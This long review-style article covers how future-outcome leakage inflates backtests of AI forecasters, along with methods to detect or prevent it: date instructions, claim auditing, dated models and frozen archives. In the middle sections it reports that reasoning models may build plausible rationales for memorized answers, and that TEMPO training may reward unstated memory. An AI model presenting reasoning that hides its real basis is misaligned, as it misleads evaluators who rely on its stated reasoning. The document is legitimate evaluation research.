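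| Model | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | 95% interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 | −0.063 to +0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | −0.058 to +0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | −0.088 to −0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | −0.000 | −0.039 to +0.026 | 0.046 |

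All five gaps were positive before the correction, and none was significantly positive afterwards. This does not rule out leakage. The leakage that Zhang and Stadie planted in their own experiment inflated scores by 0.024 on average, about half the lowest detection limit here. The two significantly negative results suggest that subtracting GPT-5's change removes too much, which would also hide leakage. Qwen3.5's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have seen outcomes from both before and after July 2025. Inflation of the same size in both periods would cancel out.

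They also looked for jumps at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two other recent models for comparison. They found no significant jumps, with detection limits from 0.053 to 0.111.

A better comparison was available for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the answers were known, so those forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). That is almost a third of the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always answering 50%. The two models in the earlier comparison had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorized the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, which may explain why the jump in that comparison was only 0.034.

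The evidence for leakage in GPT-5.5 is fairly strong but rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Comparisons at dates with no cutoff produced differences of up to 0.048, some statistically significant, but all were below the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval. A gradual loss of recency is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5.5's advantage would have had to shrink by about 0.026 a month to make the result insignificant, and after the cutoff it shrank by only 0.0015 a month. The results fit a single jump in December when the assumed cutoff was moved 30 or 60 days later, but not when it was moved 60 days earlier, though that test had only 18 questions on one side.

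Even so, an evaluator should not simply add 0.078 to GPT-5.5's Brier score. The figure describes questions near the cutoff and, as with the planted leaks, may include harm to later forecasts. Zhang and Stadie recommend publishing a corrected score only when the method measures inflation over the whole backtest. They also recommend giving the corrected score's margin of error and the assumption behind it. Otherwise the evaluator should report the jump separately and leave the score unchanged. When there is time to wait for the outcomes, they prefer questions about the future, which need no correction.

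## Can a model be made ignorant of what happened later?

Leakage is hard to measure after a test, so preventing it would be better. An evaluator can control which documents to give a model, but the model's weights may already contain the outcomes. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore later events, and the most thorough is to train a model without text written after the decision. Researchers have tried both, and several methods in between.

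### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Simulated ignorance means telling a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), using nine models and 470 or 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus (the paper gives both totals). About 200 of the questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have read the answers. The others were meant to have resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only information from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have answered both sets as if equally ignorant of the outcomes.

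Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. On a question about whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratification votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which took place after the cutoff date in its instruction.

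When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, a checking model found no reference to later information in about 98% of cases, yet the gap remained. It was larger for the three models that the paper classes as reasoning models (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), although those three referred to later information slightly less often in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had taught these models to build acceptable arguments for answers they remembered. Nine models are too few to establish that, and the paper counts OpenAI's gpt-oss models as non-reasoning although OpenAI released them as reasoning models.

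### Was it memory or recency?

Part of the gap would exist even if the models had obeyed perfectly. An obedient model using only information up to January 2023 would have to forecast the older questions at most about 15 months ahead but the newer ones at least two years ahead, so it should do worse on the newer ones. Li and colleagues reply that people on Metaculus found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But those people forecast within two weeks of each question's opening, using that day's news, so their scores don't show how hard the questions would be for someone whose information ended in January 2023.

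The reported gaps imply that the models, with the instruction in place, scored roughly 0.17 on the older questions, beating people who had much fresher news. They probably could not have done so by that margin without using information from after January 2023.

Li and colleagues also compare two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024, scored 0.204. They say the only difference is whether the questions fall before or after each model's cutoff. But DeepSeek's training data also contained more of the news leading up to each outcome, and having more recent news can look just like leakage. All the questions had a forecasting period of one to three months, but they were still at different distances from the two cutoffs.

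The comparison is still fair evidence that the instruction failed. Both models had been told to stop at January 2023, so news from autumn 2024 and the outcomes were both off limits. DeepSeek forecast slightly worse than the other model (0.23 against 0.21) on questions that were supposedly new to both. The comparison doesn't show whether knowledge of the news or of the outcomes helped DeepSeek. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. If December is right, some of the quarter's questions may have resolved after its training data ended, which would tend to shrink the difference between the models.

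Each model's scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. This is better evidence that the models remembered outcomes, because knowledge that gradually goes out of date should not cause a sharp change. But the scores are quarterly averages for only two models, so they can't show whether performance dropped suddenly or declined quickly.

One example casts doubt on how the paper sorted its questions. The paper treats a question about whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025 as one Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have known about, yet it lists that model's cutoff as January 2025. The model's reasoning also cites a report from November 25, 2024. If other questions are misplaced in the same way, the real gap is larger than the reported one.

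### Wording, and what counts as a leak

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model states facts it should not know yet. In one of its four tasks, the model has to give the exact date of an unexpected event, such as the grounding of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, while pretending that the event has not happened. The task counts only events whose dates the model could recall when asked normally. When the pretend date was a week before the event, GPT-4o gave the true date 67.3% of the time. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced this to 38.0%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate was 97.4% without that instruction and 97.7% with it, but asking the model to check its own answer reduced the rate to 20.0%.

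Another task asked for a company's share price a year ahead and counted an answer as a leak if it was very close to the true price. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's leaks from 86.6% to 7.2%, but it also increased the average gap between the model's predictions and human analysts' from about $72 to $491. The model gave the true price less often, but it did not predict what an informed person would have predicted at the time.

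Those models date from 2024. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the event-date task with newer ones. On average, GPT-5.4 leaked the date in 22% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%. When the pretend date was one day before the event, all three leaked in 44–50% of cases. The paper also found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" works better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both work better before the question than after it. The date is the same in every version, so a model that reliably compared each fact with the date would perform equally well with all of them.

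### The same statistics with a different date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later information, even when nobody knows what it would have forecast without that information. Eliseev and Seleznev gave models the US interest rate, growth and inflation for a real date, such as May 15, 2005. They told the models to use no other information from after May 15, 2002 and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then sent the same prompt but gave today's date as February 15, 2030. A model that follows the instruction uses the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

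They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed. The differences between versions were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. With the same figures dated 2030, they gave more weight to inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date often contained nothing from after the cutoff, and looked suspicious only when compared with its explanations for 2030.

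Failing the test does not prove that a model used the outcome. In the 2008 example, the models were supposed to know nothing after November 2005, but Kimi-K2 mentioned financial stress from the intervening years. That broke the instruction, but a forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the stress. A model might also react to a date for some unrelated reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts across various future dates. The forecasts usually changed much less between those dates than between the real date and 2030, but in a few cases for Qwen3 the changes were about as large.

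They also ran a version in which the cutoff and today's date were the same. All three models failed this too, but the failure is harder to interpret because a model may legitimately know more about 2008 than about 2030. One response clearly leaked later information. It was a forecast dated August 2008 in which Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

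If a model doesn't follow the instruction, another program can check its work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a program that splits a model's explanation into single factual claims and finds the earliest date each could have been public. A claim counts as a leak if that date is later than the as-of date. The program looks up most dates in outside sources and uses the latest day a vague date could mean, so it treats "in 2023" as December 31, 2023.

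Some leaked claims matter more than others, so the method also measures how much each one contributed to the answer. It runs the model again with different subsets of the claims and records the prediction score each time. A claim's weight is what economists call its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the claims could be introduced.

Suppose a model is predicting how a cruise company's shares will do after December 2019. Claim A, that the company has large debts, was public by then. Claim B, that ports closed to cruise ships in 2020, was not. On its own, A adds 0.2 to the score and B adds 0.5, while together they add 0.6. A therefore adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. B adds 0.5 or 0.4, for an average of 0.45. Only half of the claims leaked, but they account for

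0.45 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 75%

of the reasoning behind the answer. With 20 claims there are over a million subsets, so the researchers estimate the weights from a sample.

TimeSPEC, a system built on this idea, uses the claim checks to correct the answer. The model searches for documents using a date filter and drafts an answer with reasons. A supervisor program removes any leaked claims. If it finds any, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks. The model then writes its final answer using only the original question and the approved claims.

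On 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, Qwen3.5-35B with date-filtered search and no supervisor had a leakage rate of 13.1%, weighted by influence as in the example. TimeSPEC reduced this to 1.8%. The average Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.146 to 0.161, but was still better than the 0.195 the model got with just an instruction about the date.

### Training a model to respect a date

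Claim checking is slow and expensive because it must be repeated for every answer. Ding and colleagues instead train the model to recognize leaks. They give it a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, and train it to write a critique explaining whether the answer uses anything from after the date. GPT-5.4 wrote the critiques used for training. For a question about Twitter as of May 2015, for example, the model should accept the 140-character limit but reject Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022. The researchers vary the cutoff date and the instruction's wording and position so that the model can't succeed by memorizing one form of the prompt.

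After this training, the model answers questions without writing a critique. For a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, leaks on the event-date task fell from 76.8% to 0.8%. Training the same model to imitate correct answers reduced them only to 35.5%. When the task was to list facts about a Wikipedia topic as of a past date, leaks fell less, from 21.8% to 14.0%, and the share of accurate facts rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. Leaks did not fall when the critique checked only whether facts were true, regardless of date.

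The event-date result needs careful interpretation, because a model that refuses to give a date does not leak later information. Refusing is the right response to a question about an unforeseeable accident, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants a forecast.

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model both to date its evidence honestly and to predict well. The model writes several answers to each question, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer in the group contains a leaked claim, each answer's reward depends only on its own number of leaks: 1 for none, 0.61 for one, and 0.37 for two. The model can earn a reward for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a leak.

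### Does removing stated leaks remove the memory?

A model can leave a fact out of its explanation and still be influenced by it. If it learned in training that cruise companies did badly in 2020, it might pick out reasons to expect this that were public in 2019, such as their debts. Each claim would pass a date check, but the outcome would have influenced which claims the model chose and how it weighed them. Zhang, Chen and Stadie write that under TimeSPEC "no unaudited parametric content" can influence the final answer. This claim is too strong, because the same weights produce the final answer, and the paper later concedes that the leaked information is blocked rather than removed.

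Rankings of shares during the pandemic can be used to look for silent knowledge. TEMPO's evaluation asked models to rank groups of five companies from the same sector by their returns over six months. All 100 groups were from between December 2019 and June 2020. A score of 0.5 means no skill and 1 means a perfect ranking. The table also shows scores on rankings whose results came out after the models' training, so the models could not have remembered them. The leakage rate is the proportion of claims that came from after the as-of date.

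| Method | Qwen3-30B: stated leaks | Qwen3-30B: score | Qwen3.5-35B: stated leaks | Qwen3.5-35B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.4% | 0.584 | 12.7% | 0.690 |
| Date-filtered search | 9.8% | 0.578 | 6.8% | 0.603 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.7% | 0.517 | 1.5% | 0.590 |
| TEMPO | 2.5% | 0.625 | 2.4% | 0.630 |
| Instruction only, unseen results | 0.7% | 0.476 | 0.2% | 0.497 |

Neither model showed any skill at this task when it could not have seen the results. With TimeSPEC, the older model fell to about the same level, but the newer one still scored 0.590. If the 100 rankings were independent, luck would typically move the average by only about 0.025.

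Zhang and Stadie read TEMPO's scores of 0.625 and 0.630 as proof of prediction from legitimate information, but it is at least as plausible that the scores reflect remembered outcomes that the answers don't mention. Once an answer's listed evidence contains no leaks, the training rewards accuracy on past events that the model may remember. A model could earn that reward through either better reasoning or unmentioned memory. The older model's score was higher after training than before, even though its stated leaks fell, which fits either explanation.

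The obvious test would be to give the trained models the unseen rankings. The table's last row comes from the untrained models, so it doesn't show how the trained ones would do. It also covers a different period, and some companies may have been easier to rank in 2020 for reasons that were public in 2019. The rankings all cover the same few months, so they are not fully independent. Still, an evaluator should not treat a low rate of stated leaks as evidence that a backtest is free of leaks.

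### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to remove whatever might trigger the memory. An evaluator can call a company "Company A", so the model has to rely on the documents it is given. Some tests of trading agents hide the names of shares and the dates.

Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, shows how hard it is to hide a company's identity from a model. Ye took 453 financial reports that US companies had filed with the regulator and replaced the companies' names and other identifiers, keeping the dates and figures. A search for the known identifiers found none left. Ye then gave two models three passages about each company and asked which company it was. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 65.6% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 79.2%. A description of a company's products or an exact revenue figure can identify the company as well as its name does. An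 evaluator could remove those details too, but the model is supposed to base its forecast on them.

Hiding a company's name also removes legitimate knowledge. An analyst in 2018 would have known much about Amazon that was not in its latest report. In Ye's tests, agents had to predict which of two companies would grow faster. Qwen was right in 36 of 48 cases with the real names and 31 without them. The five-case difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the names could have given Qwen either leaked or legitimate knowledge. DeepSeek was right in 29 cases either way. Both models made more searches when the names were hidden.

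Changing the date has the same drawback. In May 2021, US growth over the previous year was 0.4% and inflation was 4.2%. Economists knew that the economy was recovering from the pandemic. When Eliseev and Seleznev presented these figures as if they came from 2030, the models no longer had that context and forecast lower growth. The forecasts contained less hindsight, but they were also based on less information than economists had in 2021. The method can't be used for many questions, such as those about elections, where a forecaster can't say much without knowing the country or the candidates.

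### Watching what an agent looks up

An agent that chooses its own searches could be using hindsight even if every document it cites is old. For example, if it remembers that a company did well, it might search for evidence about that company first. Ye's main experiment, published in October 2026, tested for this.

In each of the 48 tasks, an agent had to predict which of two companies would have higher revenue growth in the coming year. One task compared the chipmaker AMD with Amazon as of February 28, 2018, using only reports filed before that date. Before running the agents, Ye asked each model for the companies' later revenues without giving it any documents. Qwen came within 5% of the true figure in 49% of attempts and DeepSeek in 84%. Ye predicted that if a model remembered one company's revenue better than the other's, showing the agent the real names would lead it to investigate the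 better-remembered company more.

Showing the names did not clearly shift either agent's searches toward the company it remembered better. Qwen's searches showed no clear shift in the 28 tasks where it remembered one company better than the other. In DeepSeek's 20 such tasks, showing the names reduced its tool calls about the better-remembered company by about 4.7 more than its calls about the other one. DeepSeek may have had less need to look up what it already knew.

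To test that explanation, Ye put one company's future revenue directly in the prompt. The agent's searches hardly changed, but its final answer moved toward that company in 17 tasks and away from it in 4. Future information can therefore change an agent's decision without changing its searches much, so a search log with nothing odd in it does not show that the agent decided without hindsight.

In the experiment, DeepSeek could recall most of the future revenues when asked, yet it was right in only 29 of 48 tasks, where guessing would get about 24. This gives some reason to think it was not drawing fully on that memory, although a figure within 5% is not always precise enough to show which company grew faster. A model's ability to recall an outcome therefore does not prove that it used it. Ye's comparison also has a weakness, since the agents could probably identify many of the companies even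 when their names were hidden.

### Models that never read the later text

Training a model from scratch on text written before a chosen date is the only method that deals with the weights directly. Zhang, Chen and Stadie list several families of such models, including ChronoGPT from 2025 and DatedGPT from 2026. Each new cutoff date requires a new model. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the models available for economic forecasting are several orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary modern ones because of the cost.

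*SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of 13 models for scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each model learns only from papers, patents and web pages produced by the end of its year. The developers date each document by the latest time its text could have been produced, so a page that was later revised does not count as old. They also build a separate tokenizer for each year. A tokenizer divides text into the pieces a model reads, and it gives common words their own pieces. One built in 2025 might have a piece for "COVID", so a 2018 model that used it would contain information from after 2018. These models fill in missing words and are not designed to hold a conversation.

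Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back much further in *A Language Model from 1913*, training TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Teaching such a model to answer questions normally requires modern examples, which could bring in modern knowledge, so they restricted the example answers to words from their historical sources. They also wrote a test covering 2,344 historical events to measure the model's knowledge of its own time and detect any knowledge of later events.

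Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they used material from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias to teach it to follow instructions. They then trained it to produce answers that another language model rated higher. If that model was modern, its ratings may have introduced some modern ideas.

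Misdated text is a more direct problem. A scanned book from 1890 may include an introduction from 1960, and a library catalog may list a later edition under the date of the first. According to AI Beat's *talkie 1930 vintage llm* (2026), Talkie's developers acknowledge that some information about Franklin D. Roosevelt and the Second World War got past their filtering. Some information about Roosevelt is legitimate, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but information about the war is not.

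*Introducing talkie* also measures surprise, meaning how low a probability Talkie assigns to a text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise increased for events after the cutoff, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. This suggests that Talkie has not absorbed much later history, but the check is coarse. A few leaked facts would hardly affect the average for a decade, and changes in vocabulary could raise the surprise of a description even if the training data had included the event.

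### What these models lose

*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. The table shows some of its results. Higher scores are better for knowledge and for date fidelity, which measures how well a model's writing fits the intended period. The last column shows how many years off the writing was.

| Model | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (instruction-tuned) | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
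| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.5 | 4.8 | 105.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 |

Talkie scored far lower than the best modern models on knowledge of the past, even though it was trained on much more text from the period in proportion to its size. But it scored only slightly lower than Qwen2.5 7B, the modern model closest to it in size, so the old training text may not be the main reason for its low score. Talkie's developers have released a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation, which allows a fairer comparison. The results also depend on the form of the test. When *Chronologic* compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, instead of having them write their own, the basic version of Talkie did best in every category.

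Kimi K3 matched the period's style better than Talkie, although its training data presumably covers the years since. A convincing period style is therefore no evidence that a model lacks information about later events.

Some researchers hope to use dated models to test whether a machine could make later scientific discoveries. For example, a model trained only on text written up to 1913 would have no data on Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915. There is little evidence so far on whether a model could make such a discovery. Measuring how unlikely a model rates later events doesn't show whether it could work out a new theory. A success would be convincing only if the developers could rule out misdated text in the training data, since a single passage might contain the idea. A failure would be hard to interpret, because models this small also fail at much easier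 problems.

The larger difficulty for an evaluator is that a backtest of a dated model measures only that model's competence. It doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would have forecast the events of 2008 with only the information available then. A dated model can still serve as the clean model in a difference-in-differences comparison, but it is so much weaker than the model being tested that it is probably a poor match.

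## How can the information of a past date be rebuilt for a test?

To give an agent only documents that were available on a past date, many evaluators build a frozen archive, a collection of dated documents that does not change after capture. They have to capture the documents, date them, choose an as-of date, filter every tool the agent can use, rank search results without using later information, and score the forecasts. Hindcast, the July 2026 backtest on settled Polymarket questions, shows how each step works and where later information can still leak in.

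### Capturing and dating the documents

Ye and colleagues built Hindcast's archive from Pushshift, a public collection of Reddit discussions that comes in monthly files. The archive covers 20 forums over the 25 months from January 2024 to January 2026. After they dropped very short documents and those with few votes or replies, about 18.3 million documents remained, of which 220,943 were posts and the rest were comments. If someone later edits or deletes a post on Reddit, the archived copy stays the same. Each copy also includes the exact time the original was posted.

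News articles rarely have such reliable dates. Common Crawl, which copies news pages continuously, records when it captured each one. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) dates news articles by this capture time. The stored text must have been public by then, so the date can be too late but not too early. With an as-of date of July 1, the test excludes an article that appeared on June 29 but was captured on July 2, although a forecaster could have read it. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the publication or modification date in the page's own data, or the capture time if there is none. This keeps more articles, but it also lets in later text whenever a newspaper updates an article without changing its date.

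### Searching as of a past date

Hindcast sets each question's as-of date to the day before the market closed or January 31, 2026, when the archive ends, whichever is earlier. Most of the markets closed after the archive ended. The median gap between the as-of date and the close was 23 days.

An agent can search the archive or open a particular post, comment, discussion or author's history. Either way, the database compares each document's posting time with the as-of date and returns only the earlier documents. It checks every document because a discussion that began before the as-of date may contain later replies. As a second safeguard, searches skip the monthly files after the as-of date. Both safeguards run in the database, so they work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

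Hindcast ranks results with a neural retrieval model that turns the query and each post into a list of numbers and returns the posts whose lists are most similar to the query's. Wang and colleagues rank by matching words instead. Their method gives rare words more weight, so they measure how rare each word is using only documents from before the as-of date.

### What the archive was worth

Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 216 questions, with and without the archive. Searching the archive improved the mean Brier score of eight models. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.234 to 0.179, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 73%. The score of the ninth, a small DeepSeek model, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318. Six models did better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, when they had the archive, compared with three without it.

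The archive helped the models most on sports and awards questions and hurt them most on entertainment questions. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week, and most songs did not. The models usually answered no without the archive, but with it they often treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would reach the top.

Hindcast also records the market's price on the as-of date, but the published results give no Brier score for those prices, so they don't show whether any model beat the market. *Forecast-Dojo* does make this comparison. Research tools improved the scores of all 12 models it tested, but the best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498, on a version of the Brier score that allows for several options. Ye, Wang and colleagues had removed events for which the market price already made the actual outcome nearly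 certain, but they don't describe removing events for which it made a wrong outcome nearly certain. This selection should have made the market look worse than it was, yet the market still beat every model.

### Where hindsight can remain

The most serious weakness in Hindcast is how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 3,427 markets that had resolved yes or no. For each market, a language model searched the archive and judged how strongly the posts there supported the correct answer. They kept only markets with strong support. This excluded events that Reddit had hardly discussed, but also events where the discussion had favored the wrong answer.

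Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 70% for each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. A strict filter of this kind would keep those 70 and drop the 30 that did not happen.

| Forecast for every event | Mean Brier score, all 100 events | Mean Brier score, the 70 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

The honest forecaster does better on the full set, but the overconfident one looks perfect after the filter. Hindcast's filter was less strict than this, since the song questions still misled the models. But searching the archive probably improved the results more than it would have on unfiltered questions.

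Ye and colleagues then chose roughly equal numbers of markets that ended in yes and in no, although 83% of the resolved markets had ended in no. This stops a model from scoring well by always answering no, but it also penalizes a forecaster who correctly believes that most such events don't happen.

Wang and colleagues, who criticize Hindcast's filter, try to choose questions without using the outcomes. They look for events that were pending and widely followed on the as-of date, using calendars and news from before that date and markets that were open on it. But they acknowledge that some of their 287 questions were written with the outcomes visible.

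A smaller concern is that Hindcast's vote and comment counts may reflect later events. Ye and colleagues dropped documents with a voting score below 5 and posts with fewer than three comments. They describe the monthly files as captured at posting time, but a new post has no votes or replies, so the counts must have been recorded later. If they were recorded after the event, a little-noticed post that predicted an upset might have passed the filter only because readers came back to praise it. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

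A retrieval model built after an event could also favor posts that name the eventual winner. This can't happen for most of Hindcast's questions, because the model dates from 2025 and the markets closed after January 2026. It would be a risk for questions about 2024, which the archive also covers.

The archive doesn't prevent a model from using what it memorized in training. All nine models in the study predate the test period, but a newer model would need newer questions. Ye and colleagues suggest adding markets as models improve. They would also have to extend the archive, or an agent forecasting in January 2027 would find no posts from the previous 11 months.

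### Saving pages when the question is asked

An evaluator can also collect the documents for each question when asking it. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, sends agents to gather 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question (FutureSearch, *Backtesting with LLMs*). *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), used 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 15 million saved documents.

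Fixing the pages made it possible to separate skill at research from skill at judgment. When the models did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, against 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they all received the same research summaries, Gemini led with 0.141 and Claude scored 0.153. Claude's advantage seems to have come from finding better evidence rather than weighing it better.

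The ranking of archived pages can still change after the pages themselves are fixed. According to FutureSearch (2026), the search tool gets Google results for each query from a live service, removes pages that are not in the archive, and writes new summaries of the rest. An agent therefore reads old pages in an order set by Google's current ranking. *Backtesting with LLMs* itself lists the choice of results as one way a date-limited Google search leaks later information. Wang and colleagues add that the same query can return different results in different runs.

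The third edition has as-of dates in late April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5, the best single model on it, has a May 2026 cutoff, so FutureSearch checked whether the model had seen any outcomes. It failed all five questions about hard-to-guess events in May, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. These checks make it unlikely that the model had memorized outcomes, but FutureSearch says it cannot rule out that more recent knowledge of the spring's news helped the model search.

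### Filtering the live web

Saved pages limit an agent to what someone thought to collect. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) lets agents use the live web and filters the search results and the pages they open. Wang and colleagues object that its filter has access to the correct answer, so it may withhold a legitimate prediction because it came true. In one case, it withheld an award nomination forecast that was published two days before the announcement.

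Wang and colleagues combine an archive with live search, and their filter is given neither the question nor the answer. They tested each source separately on eight models. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from using both. Filtered web search scored at most 1.5 points higher than the archive, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The web also supplied legitimate pages that the archive lacked, so leaks probably account for only part of this difference.

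### Updating, reasoning and investing

Most of these tests require a single forecast. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) moves the as-of date forward one day at a time, from December 24, 2025 to late March 2026. Every agent receives the same news in the order it appeared, learns the answers as questions resolve, and can revise its forecasts on unresolved questions at any time. Because the agents can run programs, the researchers block web access and hide the folders of later articles. The best agent, GPT-5.5, got 25% of the 330 open-ended questions right with its top answer. Several others had negative skill scores, meaning they would have done better by making no predictions.

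*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of articles and a date check called the Temporal Gateway. Searching these articles raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 69.2% without tools, but only 52.7% after the researchers excluded questions that opened before its cutoff. Some of that drop may have occurred because the remaining questions were more recent or harder, but no date check on documents could have removed information the model had learned in training.

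Chi and colleagues also grade the agents' sources and causal explanations by comparing them with ones assembled after the event. An agent can therefore lose marks for citing evidence that was important at the time but turned out not to matter.

The same difficulty affects *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents the research papers available at a set date and asks for 500 decisions about AI research, such as which direction to pursue. Agents supported their answers with more traceable evidence than a simpler search system did. But their choices matched later developments only modestly better than those of models without search, and they often used relevant evidence to support the wrong conclusion. A sensible research direction may still fail to catch on, so a mismatch is weak evidence that any single decision was bad.

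*Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with documents that companies revise. Its database holds 3.43 million document versions, each with the time it became available, and new versions never overwrite old ones. The date limit applies to searches, downloads and calculations, though language models estimated the availability time for some documents. On 86 investment research assignments, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 out of 100 overall but 52.5 on forecasting and financial modeling. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, which may have helped its ranking.

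### Old documents in a newer system

Even a perfect archive doesn't recreate a past system if the system learns from use. In the September 2026 experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues kept the documents fixed and found that memory of later queries improved the search results. They argue that a historical test has to restore the documents, the model with its search index, and the memory of earlier use.

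They measure the effect of later memory by running the same query twice, with the same documents, ranking rule and number of memory entries. One run can use only entries from before the query, and the other can also use later ones. The difference is the Hindsight Gain:

Hindsight Gain = score with later memory allowed − score with earlier memory only.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a search system finds 70% of the relevant documents without memory, 60% with memory of earlier queries, and 64% when it can also use later queries. The Hindsight Gain is 4 percentage points. Memory of earlier queries lowers the system's score by 10 points, but a test that also allowed later queries would show a drop of only 6.

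In the experiments, allowing memory from just the next ten queries raised the share of relevant documents found by 0.7 to 1.4 points when related queries arrived close together. It made no clear difference when queries arrived in random order.

Later entries may change a test's results without changing its score, so a Hindsight Gain of zero does not prove that the test is free of later information. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report what share of the memory entries used came from after the query, which must be zero in a valid test. An evaluator can rebuild the memory years later if the system recorded when it first observed each entry. If a commercial service doesn't keep or share such records, nobody can certify that its memory belongs to the past date.

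Hindcast avoids the problem by starting afresh for each question. In *Forecast-Dojo*, an agent can forecast the same event on several dates, carrying a notebook forward from each date to the next, so the notebook never contains later information. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24%, but improved Brier scores for only six of the 12 models.

### The trade against live tests

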